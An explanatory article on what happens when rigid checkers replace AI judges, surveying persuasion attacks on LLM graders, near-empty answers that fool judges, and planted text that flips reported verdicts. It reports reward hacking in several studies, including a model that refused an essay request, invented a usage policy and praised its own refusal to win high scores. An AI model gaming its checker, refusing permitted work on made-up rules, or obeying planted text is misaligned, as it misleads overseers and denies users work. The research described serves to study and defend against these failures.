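# Where attacks move when a rigid checker replaces an AI judge

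## What changes when a rigid checker replaces an AI judge?

Many automated systems include a *checker*, which decides whether to accept something, such as an exam answer, a computer program, a mathematical proof or a customer's refund request. Developers often use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as checkers because these models can grade an essay or read an email without anyone writing a rule for every case.

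A language model judging a case reads all of its text, including anything written to persuade it. This makes it a *persuadable checker*, one whose verdict can change with how someone argues or words the case. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 models acting as judges were susceptible to persuasive language in maths solutions, and they frequently gave inflated scores to wrong ones. Subject knowledge is only a partial defence. The judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) could answer 93.2% of a set of questions about images on their own, but they rejected fewer wrong answers to those questions when a plausible explanation was attached.

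A real shop showed the same weakness. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small store in its San Francisco office, and employees talked it into giving them numerous discount codes and several free items, including a tungsten cube. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Anthropic added another AI model as manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the manager granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager and the shopkeeper were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. It helped more to add a fixed procedure that required the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

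A *rigid checker* takes this idea further, since nobody can argue with it at all. Consider an invented shop that refunds goods if the customer bought them within the last 30 days and has not opened them. An AI clerk reads the customers' emails, and a sad enough story about a blender may get a refund out of it on day 45. The owner then replaces the clerk's judgement with a rule on two fields:

refund = (days since purchase ≤ 30) and (unopened = yes)

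The story no longer has any effect, because neither field records it. But someone or something must still fill in the fields, and a customer who can influence those entries can influence the verdict.

The owner also gives up the AI judge's ability to make reasonable exceptions. A customer whose parcel was lost in the post for three weeks has a good case for a refund on day 33, but the rule can't take the delay into account. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines AI as a legal decision-maker, describes the same tension for human judges, who must be "persuadable, but not unduly so".

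### Kinds of rigid checker

The refund condition is a *fixed rule*, the simplest kind. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put rules like it between an AI agent and an airline's simulated booking system. Each rule, which they call a gate, takes the agent's proposed action and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or "reject" without using a language model.

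A *solver* is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It can test whether a claim follows from some rules by checking whether the claim's opposite contradicts them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a checker of this type, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example in which a company grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. An employee tells a chatbot that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and asks whether they can take leave. The chatbot answers yes. Language models turn this exchange into two premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and one claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true), and the solver confirms that the claim follows.

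*Proof checkers* do the corresponding job for mathematics. In Lean, the best-known example, people or AI models write both a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the *kernel*, makes the final check of whether the proof is valid. The kernel should be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that even a sound kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be the statement the author had in mind.

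A *test suite* checks software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. It does not show how the software behaves on other inputs.

The *classifier* is unlike the other rigid checkers. It is a model that developers train on labelled examples to sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. It returns a label or a score and writes no reasoning that a sender could steer, but as a statistical model it can still misread an input that differs from its training examples. An attacker can look for such inputs through *input framing*, which means changing the form, order or division of a text so that the checker reads it differently while the text keeps the same use. For checking maths answers, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends classifiers over language models that write out a judgement because it found classifiers substantially more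 robust. However, Gupta and Joshi cite one trained scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Two kinds of error

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) writes A(c) = 1 if the checker accepts case c and T(c) = 1 if the case deserves acceptance. Each is 0 otherwise. A *false acceptance* is A(c) = 1 with T(c) = 0, and a *false rejection* is A(c) = 0 with T(c) = 1. In the shop, T(c) stands for what the owner would decide with full knowledge. Refunding a blender that the customer has used for a week is a false acceptance. Refusing a refund for the lost parcel is a false rejection if the owner would have made an exception.

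The false-acceptance rate is the share of undeserving cases that are accepted, and the false-rejection rate is the share of deserving cases that are rejected. Replacing a judge with a rule tends to shift the balance between the two. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a rule-based checker had no false acceptances and 10.4% false rejections on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, while a language model had 33.6% and 16.2%. On general-science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers, largely because a correct answer can take so many forms. Test suites, which are also rigid checkers, err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends on what a checker tests and who built it.

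Some checkers give scores instead of a yes or no, and these should give better outputs higher scores. When two outputs differ in true quality, *selection error* is the probability that the checker scores the worse one higher, with ties counting as one half. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured it for checkers of explanations of decisions to allow or block an action. A checker that looked only at whether the decision was right had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as tossing a coin, because good and bad explanations both stated the right decision.

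All these figures are averages over a set of cases, but an attacker chooses which cases to submit. A rule that wrongly accepts one odd case in a thousand has a low error rate until people find that case and start submitting it.

### Who attacks

The most familiar adversary is the user, who talks to the system directly and wants a particular outcome. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI shop assistants against simulated customers with invented stories. The customers could not see the shop's policy and changed tactics whenever an assistant resisted. Averaged over six models, the assistants failed in about 39% of cases, either by taking a forbidden action, such as sending a refund to the wrong destination, or by not completing the permitted alternative. Fixed checks on the assistants' actions reduced this to about 31%. Those checks used the proposed action, the database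 and earlier tool results, so they could miss a violation that showed only in the conversation. Users who know the policy are probably more dangerous. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), persuasion built around the policy worked better than emotional manipulation.

A *third party* takes no part in the conversation but plants text where the system will later read it, such as in a document it retrieves. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) considers an attacker who has no access to the solver or the model's instructions and needs to control only some of the surrounding text.

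The remaining adversary is a *model in training*, which can exploit the checker without intending to. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, even if they are wrong. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its measured score without doing the intended task. Ray stresses that this takes only repeated feedback, not access to the checker's code. In trials with a deliberately faulty maths checker and a fixed pool of answer templates, in 94 cases out of 100 a blind search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the checker accepted.

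Arunkumar and colleagues saw the same thing happen in actual training. They rewarded a model for citing reasons sufficient to explain a decision, but the checker did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features of the case when only three determined the decision. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while the explanations' true quality, which the experimenters could compute exactly, fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

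### The stages of a system with a rigid checker

A rigid checker depends on other stages to put each case into a form it can process and to deliver its verdict to whoever acts on it. The table follows a refund request through the shop and gives one possible attack for each stage.

| Stage | What happens in the shop | One possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer sends a message and a photo of the goods. | An AI-made photo shows an intact seal on a box that the customer has opened. |
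| Translation | A language model turns the message and photo into the two fields. | The customer describes a used item in words that lead the model to enter "unopened". |
| Rule | The shop's written condition applies to the fields. | The customer returns a sealed item from last year with last week's receipt, since no field links the item to the receipt. |
| Checking software | A program computes the verdict. | The customer leaves out the date, which the program counts as zero days. |
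| Report of the verdict | A language model passes the verdict on to the customer and the payments desk. | Text that someone planted in the order notes leads the model to report a refusal as an approval. |

The sad story that worked on the clerk is not in the table, but an attack can still succeed if any one of these stages fails. *Relocation* means that successful attacks move from the checker's judgement to another part of the system.

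If the software has no bugs, the checker guarantees that the verdict follows from the fields and the rule, whatever else the customer wrote. A classifier guarantees less, since nothing ensures that its label is right. The checker's guarantee can make a large difference. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues ran, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled the task correctly in 16 out of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 out of 16. The gate succeeded because it took the facts from the airline's own database, which the customer could not alter. The shop's purchase date is similarly protected if the shop looks it up in its own records. The "unopened" field is much weaker because the shop depends on what the customer sends.

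A rigid checker guarantees nothing about the truth of its inputs, because it reaches a verdict from a false field just as reliably as from a true one. Fraudsters already exploit this. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes a man who sent online sellers AI-made pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit. He collected more than 100 refunds on goods worth over 16,000 yuan and resold the fruit, which was sound, before a court in Hunan convicted him of fraud. *AI Refund Scam* (Song, 2026) reports that a customer in Los Angeles tried the same method with a picture of a burnt pizza, but the pizzeria's owner noticed.

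Using a rigid checker requires translating the written policy into a formal rule once and then translating every new case into fields. *Autoformalization* is the use of an AI model to translate ordinary language into a formal language that a machine can check, and a *faithful translation* is one that means what the original meant. AWS says that its translation step may contain errors and that the solver's result is reliable only if the translation is correct. Its system has several language models translate the same text and treats their agreement as a measure of confidence. Errors in translating the policy can be serious. The system in *NOMOS* (2026) was compiling a shop's policy into gates when it turned the instruction to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation into a candidate rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The rule also blocked the only tools that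 could authenticate anyone. An automatic check for such deadlocks found the problem.

A perfectly translated rule can still have a *specification gap*, a case that it accepts but its writers would reject, or the reverse. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the checker may find the claim valid. When Arunkumar and colleagues deleted just one rule from a policy with 124,416 possible cases, about 10% of the decisions changed. Gaps also hurt honest users. Reddy and colleagues found that one of the airline gates, meant to stop incorrect baggage charges, blocked 42 actions, 40 of which were correct.

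The checking software is a separate stage because a program may implement the written rule incorrectly. Ray lists ordinary programming mistakes of this kind, such as a maths checker that accepts the first number anywhere in an answer. Designers also have to choose what happens when the checker crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, so a crash has the same effect as an approval. They chose this to avoid accidentally blocking legitimate requests.

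After the solver reaches a verdict, a language model puts it into words, a step called *narration*. Huang and Deng show that planted text can reverse the conclusion at this step while the solver's verdict stays correct. Even when the report is accurate, the application that receives an "invalid" verdict still has to act on it. AWS notes that its solver-based checks only return findings and do not block content.

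## Why would attacks move instead of stopping?

The shop's new system fails if any one of its stages fails. How often that happens depends on whether the failures are accidents or attacks.

Suppose first that nobody is attacking. Stage i makes a mistake with probability pᵢ, and mistakes at different stages are independent. Every stage works with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), so if any mistake counts as a failure,

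P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An attacker does not have to wait for an accident. Let aᵢ be the probability that an attack aimed at stage i succeeds. An attacker who knows these probabilities can pick the stage with the largest one, so

P(attack succeeds) ≥ max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The attacker may do better than this minimum by combining attacks or trying again. Strengthening any stage other than the weakest does not change the minimum.

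The numbers in this example are invented. Customers can fool a shop's AI clerk 30% of the time, so the owner replaces the clerk's judgement with the written rule. Attacks now succeed 12% of the time against the step that turns messages and photos into fields, 5% against gaps in the rule, 0.1% against the checking software and 14% against the step that reports the verdict. A customer who attacks only one stage therefore succeeds at most 14% of the time. If the attacks don't interfere with each other, a customer who attacks all four stages in a single request succeeds 1 − (0.88 × 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.86) = 28.2% of the time, which is close to the original 30%.

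| System | Attack on the weakest stage | Attack on all stages at once |
|---|---|---|
| AI clerk | 30% | 30% |
| Written rule, four stages | 14% | 28.2% |
| Same, with perfect checking software | 14% | 28.1% |
| Same, with the report closed to attack | 12% | 16.5% |
| Same, with report and translation closed | 5% | 5.1% |

Securing the weakest stage gains only two percentage points against a customer who picks one target, because the translation stage is almost as weak. The gain is always the gap between the weakest stage and the next weakest. Perfecting the checking software gains next to nothing, although it is the easiest stage to get a mathematical proof for.

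The calculation assumes attackers know where the weak stage is. Someone who picks one of the four at random succeeds only 7.8% of the time. But attackers can learn from failed attempts and from each other, and three independent tries at the report have a 36.4% chance of at least one success.

### Can a rule be free of gaps?

The rule would stop being a target if raising its score could never make the real outcome worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible for a model in training. Such a model follows a *policy*, which sets the probability of each action in each situation. The *true reward* measures what the developers want, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training uses. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such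 that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the behaviour worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no selection scores higher than another on it while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner values these at 1 and 2.

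Even the two-room proxy is safe only if the robot never acts randomly. Suppose the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads. It earns half a point on average from both the proxy and the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and a full point from the owner, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

The main theorem generalises this. If a model can follow any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The same holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

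Attacks would move instead of stopping because expected reward is a weighted sum. A policy determines how often the model takes each action in each situation, and the reward function supplies the weights. A model that can mix actions in any proportion can adjust these frequencies in many directions. Given two reward functions, some small adjustment raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, unless both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same expected reward.

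A checker that passes or fails answers becomes hackable if it wrongly accepts even one incorrect answer. Suppose a checker for a single maths question makes one such mistake. A model that gives the right answer half the time, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that the checker rejects, passes 50% of the time. A model that always gives the wrongly accepted answer passes 100% of the time, even though it is never correct.

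If the model must choose from a finite list of policies, such as those without randomness, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and is not constant. To prove this, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward until it reverses the ranking of two policies. Before the reversal, the changed reward ranks two policies as tied, which does not contradict the true reward's ranking. They conclude that developers have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the possible policies, limiting how hard training optimises the score, or using methods that don't optimise a reward.

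The theorem applies only to environments with finitely many situations and actions, and to rewards that depend on the current step alone. It shows that a harmful way to raise the score exists, but not how likely training is to find it or how much harm it would do. The definition also counts harmless conflicts between the proxy and true rewards, and Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict". A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy reward and a high true one, and the possibility of such behaviour is enough to make the pair hackable.

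*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. An imperfect score can be safe to optimise by this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy produces one that is not hackable in this sense. So a rule with gaps may still be good enough, depending on how hard anyone searches for them.

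### What happened with verified software

Programmers made a similar change long before AI judges existed. In *formal verification*, they use a machine-checked proof to show that a program meets a written specification, instead of relying on testing and their own judgement. Two studies, one from 2011 and one from 2017, looked for the errors that remained in verified software.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid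 programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Six of its bugs were in the front end, which handles the source code first and was not yet covered by the proofs. Two more came from the formal description of one type of processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number. The next program in the chain caught those two errors. There were also a few crashes. But Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, although all the other compilers had bugs there and Csmith was designed to test those stages most thoroughly.

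CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011, about six years of processor time testing the development version with Csmith had found no wrong code. This is encouraging for replacing judgement with proof, because strengthening the next weak stage did not expose another. However, Csmith left out some features of C, such as floating-point numbers, and random programs don't target weak spots as an attacker would.

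In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems run on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when machines crash or messages get lost. The procedures for this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly, but all three systems came with machine-checked proofs that they implemented their protocols correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code, simulating faults such as duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes, and checking whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others, and they found 16 bugs.

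| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | None |
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A server treated part of a client's data as extra commands. |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required each request to take effect only once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the proving program had crashed. |

The specification bug in the table was in IronFleet. Its code guarded against duplicate requests, but when the researchers changed seven lines to switch the guard off, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never understood the specification to include this property. Whether the specification had a gap therefore depends on what its writers and users expected.

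The faulty tool read a first message that listed no errors and stopped before a second message that reported the crash. It would then approve any program, including one that asserted something false. The fault was not in the verifier's core, though the study was not designed to find bugs there.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs. Twelve of the bugs were in protocols, so verification does seem to protect the part it covers. But those twelve were only about 2% of the sample. The storage layer accounted for 230 and management tools for 160.

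The studies show where an attacker should look once part of a system has a proof. In all three verified systems, the known bugs lay outside the protocols, mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary. The researchers' testing kit, which focused on that boundary, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Neither study shows bugs moving, however. The connecting code would probably have had the same faults without any proofs, and the verified systems were small prototypes that lacked many features of the unverified ones.

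### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this kind of assurance to powerful AI systems. It argues that tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none is left. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. Civil engineering is a more hopeful precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

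Their proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where it is uncertain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as a research area.

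The verifier is a rigid checker, and its verdict is only as good as the specification and the world model it relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues know this and grade ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. Specifications run from level 0, which means having no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. At level 2, an AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language, which brings back a checker that can be persuaded. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to models proved to follow from the laws of physics.

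#### Objections to the world model

Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars covered bugs in the code, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

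Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking whether a DNA sequence could be harmful before a machine makes it. Dickson replies that a precise prediction would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls this sort of proposal "wildly past the state of the art".

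Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, speaking only for herself. She mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to rule out a fire. Similarly, she argues, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to show that it cannot infect people, without simulating a whole body.

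Ammann acknowledges that this kind of caution has a drawback, since the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It avoids false acceptances by making more false rejections. The test also answers a narrower question than the one Dickson asked, because a DNA sequence might do harm without being a virus. Even with a sound model of infection, the test would miss such harm because its specification covers only infection.

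Dalrymple and colleagues add that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to discount a guarantee for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But the bound ε has to hold for whatever the AI system chooses to do. If engineers estimate it from ordinary operation, a system that searches for high-scoring plans may end up in the situations where the model is wrong.

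Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup system if they diverge. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes monitoring but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Monitoring would still have a point, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor tests that. However, the monitor and the backup system are also stages that can fail.

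#### Objections to the specification

"Harm" is hard to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dickson makes the same point about misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical.

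Ammann proposes a narrower specification that lists the states a particular system must avoid, such as an overload in an electrical grid, without trying to capture human values. People can read and criticise such a list, which is harder to do with values a model has learned in training. She accepts that this does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and critical software.

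A very capable AI system could also hide a harmful effect inside a solution that passes verification. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which would convey at most one bit of information. This would close off the hidden channel, but only for tasks that have a single correct answer or can be restated to have one.

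Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but talk about advanced AI in general to show that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection, and that AI tools will make models and specifications much easier to write. Dickson agrees that AI will help with proofs but thinks modelling and specification are harder. The weakest-stage argument supports Dickson on where to spend effort, because a better verifier does little for a system whose world model is the easiest part to exploit. It isn't a reason to reject the approach in domains where engineers can write a good model and specification.

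### What would count against relocation

An experiment could show that attacks on a given system stopped instead of moving. Suppose 100 customers try to cheat the invented shop before the change and another 100 try afterwards. Before the change, 30 succeed, all by persuading the clerk. Afterwards, 14 succeed, all through the report of the verdict, so 14 successes have moved and 16 have stopped. If only one customer in the second group succeeded, and successes had not risen at any other stage, the attacks would have stopped working.

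The second group has to be free to choose new targets and have as much time and information as the first. Repeating the old attacks proves little, because the sad story can't affect a rule that never reads it. The owner should also count the refunds customers actually received, since counting failures at each known stage would miss an attack on a stage nobody had listed.

The experiment should also include honest customers, because a shop that refuses every refund stops all attacks but also refuses customers who are owed refunds. Even 100 failed attempts don't prove that a system is safe, because they are statistically compatible with a success rate of about 3%.

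## How are AI judges fooled, and what happened where a rule took over?

Few published experiments come close to that design. Many researchers have attacked AI judges, but only a handful have trained the same model against both a judge and a rule.

### Persuasive wording

*Can You Trick the Grader?* took up to 100 questions from each of six collections of maths problems and had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write a solution to each with a deliberate mistake in it. Judges scored every solution from 0 to 5 with and without added persuasive language, which separated the effect of persuasion from the quality of the answer. Of the seven persuasive techniques, three claimed that the judge had approved similar reasoning before (consistency), that most people agreed, or that an expert had checked the work. The other four flattered the judge, asked for pity, asked it to reward the writer's effort (reciprocity),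 or appealed to its identity as a logical model.

The main results cover four judges on six collections, which gives 24 average scores for each technique. Reciprocity raised 23 of them, consistency 22 and pity only 7. The most a single technique raised an average was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. Combining two techniques raised another judge's average by up to 10.6%. But when GPT-4o was the judge, the claim that most people agreed lowered the average score on all six collections.

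These shifts are small. Arguably more worrying, the four judges gave the faulty solutions average scores of between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5 without any persuasion, although some of this may have been partial credit for sound steps. A small shift can still decide a close comparison. When one judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, adding a consistency appeal to one side raised that side's share of wins from 36% to 42%, and most of the gain came from ties.

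Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques, including consistency, but did not help against reciprocity. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make the problem worse, because the persuasive claims often ended up in its reasoning.

An explanation can mislead a judge without being manipulative. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. A filter that looks for flattery or pleading would therefore miss much of the problem.

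### Nearly empty answers

Some successful attacks contain no argument. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, report finding this by accident while training a model on questions with known answers. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and replied yes or no. During training, the judge kept accepting responses even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) and consisted only of phrases that announce a solution, such as a heading with nothing under it.

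The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten such responses, using five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, single punctuation marks and short opening phrases in several languages. None of them contains an answer, so every acceptance is false.

| Judge | Average false acceptances | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
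| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after retraining by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Larger models were also not necessarily harder to fool. Among the Qwen2.5 models that could judge competently, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters made the fewest false acceptances, and the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

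Hiding the question from the judge, so that it saw only the response and the correct answer, greatly reduced false acceptances in maths. Qwen2.5-72B's rate on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero, possibly because a judge that sees the question solves it, matches its own solution to the correct answer, and accepts the response without properly reading it. The rate fell less on general reasoning questions, from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see such questions to grade the responses at all. Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion one.

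Retraining was the most effective repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judge almost never accepted an empty answer, and it still agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. So developers can sometimes block an attack without replacing the judge with a rule. But this retraining targeted one class of attack. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes others, including text optimised by computer search to win comparisons, and emojis that break up words and bias how the judge reads them.

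### Outputs that fool other judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that having a stronger AI judge review the results can fail badly as a safeguard. They studied open-ended requests, such as requests for essays, where no rule can check the answer.

The standard of quality was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training another model, and gpt-oss-120b scored that model's responses.

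Training against the judges that gave immediate scores produced ordinary reward hacking. Most of the trained models reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. Larger judges only delayed this. Training against the reasoning judges seemed to succeed, because the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

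The models had learned a trick, which the researchers found in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. Asked for a 350-word essay about good habits, one model refused, invented a usage policy that banned such essays, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but it still gave these outputs high scores.

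The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The trained model, a version of Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, won 89.6% of the creative writing comparisons, while Google's Gemini 2.5 won 85.2%. Another version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard general requests. Models trained from two other starting points scored lower on this benchmark, so the trick does not always transfer.

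A judge's agreement with the standard was of little use in predicting these outcomes. A judge that scored immediately reached an agreement score of 87.8 out of 100 and one that reasoned first reached 89.3, yet they led to very different outcomes. The difference seems to have arisen because the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without it led to ordinary reward hacking, which gpt-oss-120b could detect. Copying a judge's reasoning may therefore copy its blind spots, in which case a review by the original judge will miss the same faults.

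### Rules and judges in maths training

Maths questions with known answers are well suited to replacing a judge with a rule, since the rule only has to check whether two answers are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong open model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. The checkers' precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was about 99% or higher.

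The checkers' recall, the share of correct answers that they accepted, was lower. The simplest checker, which mainly compares strings of characters, had an average recall of 86%. The checker that the researchers later used in training, from the AI company Hugging Face, averaged about 93%. A typical false rejection was an answer of 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

Recall fell as the models producing the answers became stronger. The researchers attribute this to stronger models solving harder questions, whose answers the rules are more likely to misjudge. A rule that suits one generation of models may therefore reject more correct answers from the next.

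To see how much this matters, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with different checkers and measured its average score on six maths benchmarks. The untrained model scored 41.0. Training with the rule alone raised the score to 55.0, and training with a hybrid checker raised it to 57.3. The hybrid checker applied the rule first and sent only the rejected answers to a small language model, which could overturn the rejection. Using the hybrid checker added about a quarter to the training time.

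The researchers then tried to improve the small judge by training it on examples of correct verdicts. Among answers that the rule had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose too. But about 450 steps into training a model with this judge, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Its best benchmark average was 55.6, hardly above the rule alone. With a different set of maths questions, the hacked hybrid scored 55.5, against 58.7 for the rule. In a similar experiment on science questions, the model ended slightly below its score before training.

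The rule could not prevent this because of how the hybrid combined the two verdicts. With A(c) = 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, as before, the hybrid's verdict is

A_hybrid(c) = max(A_rule(c), A_judge(c))

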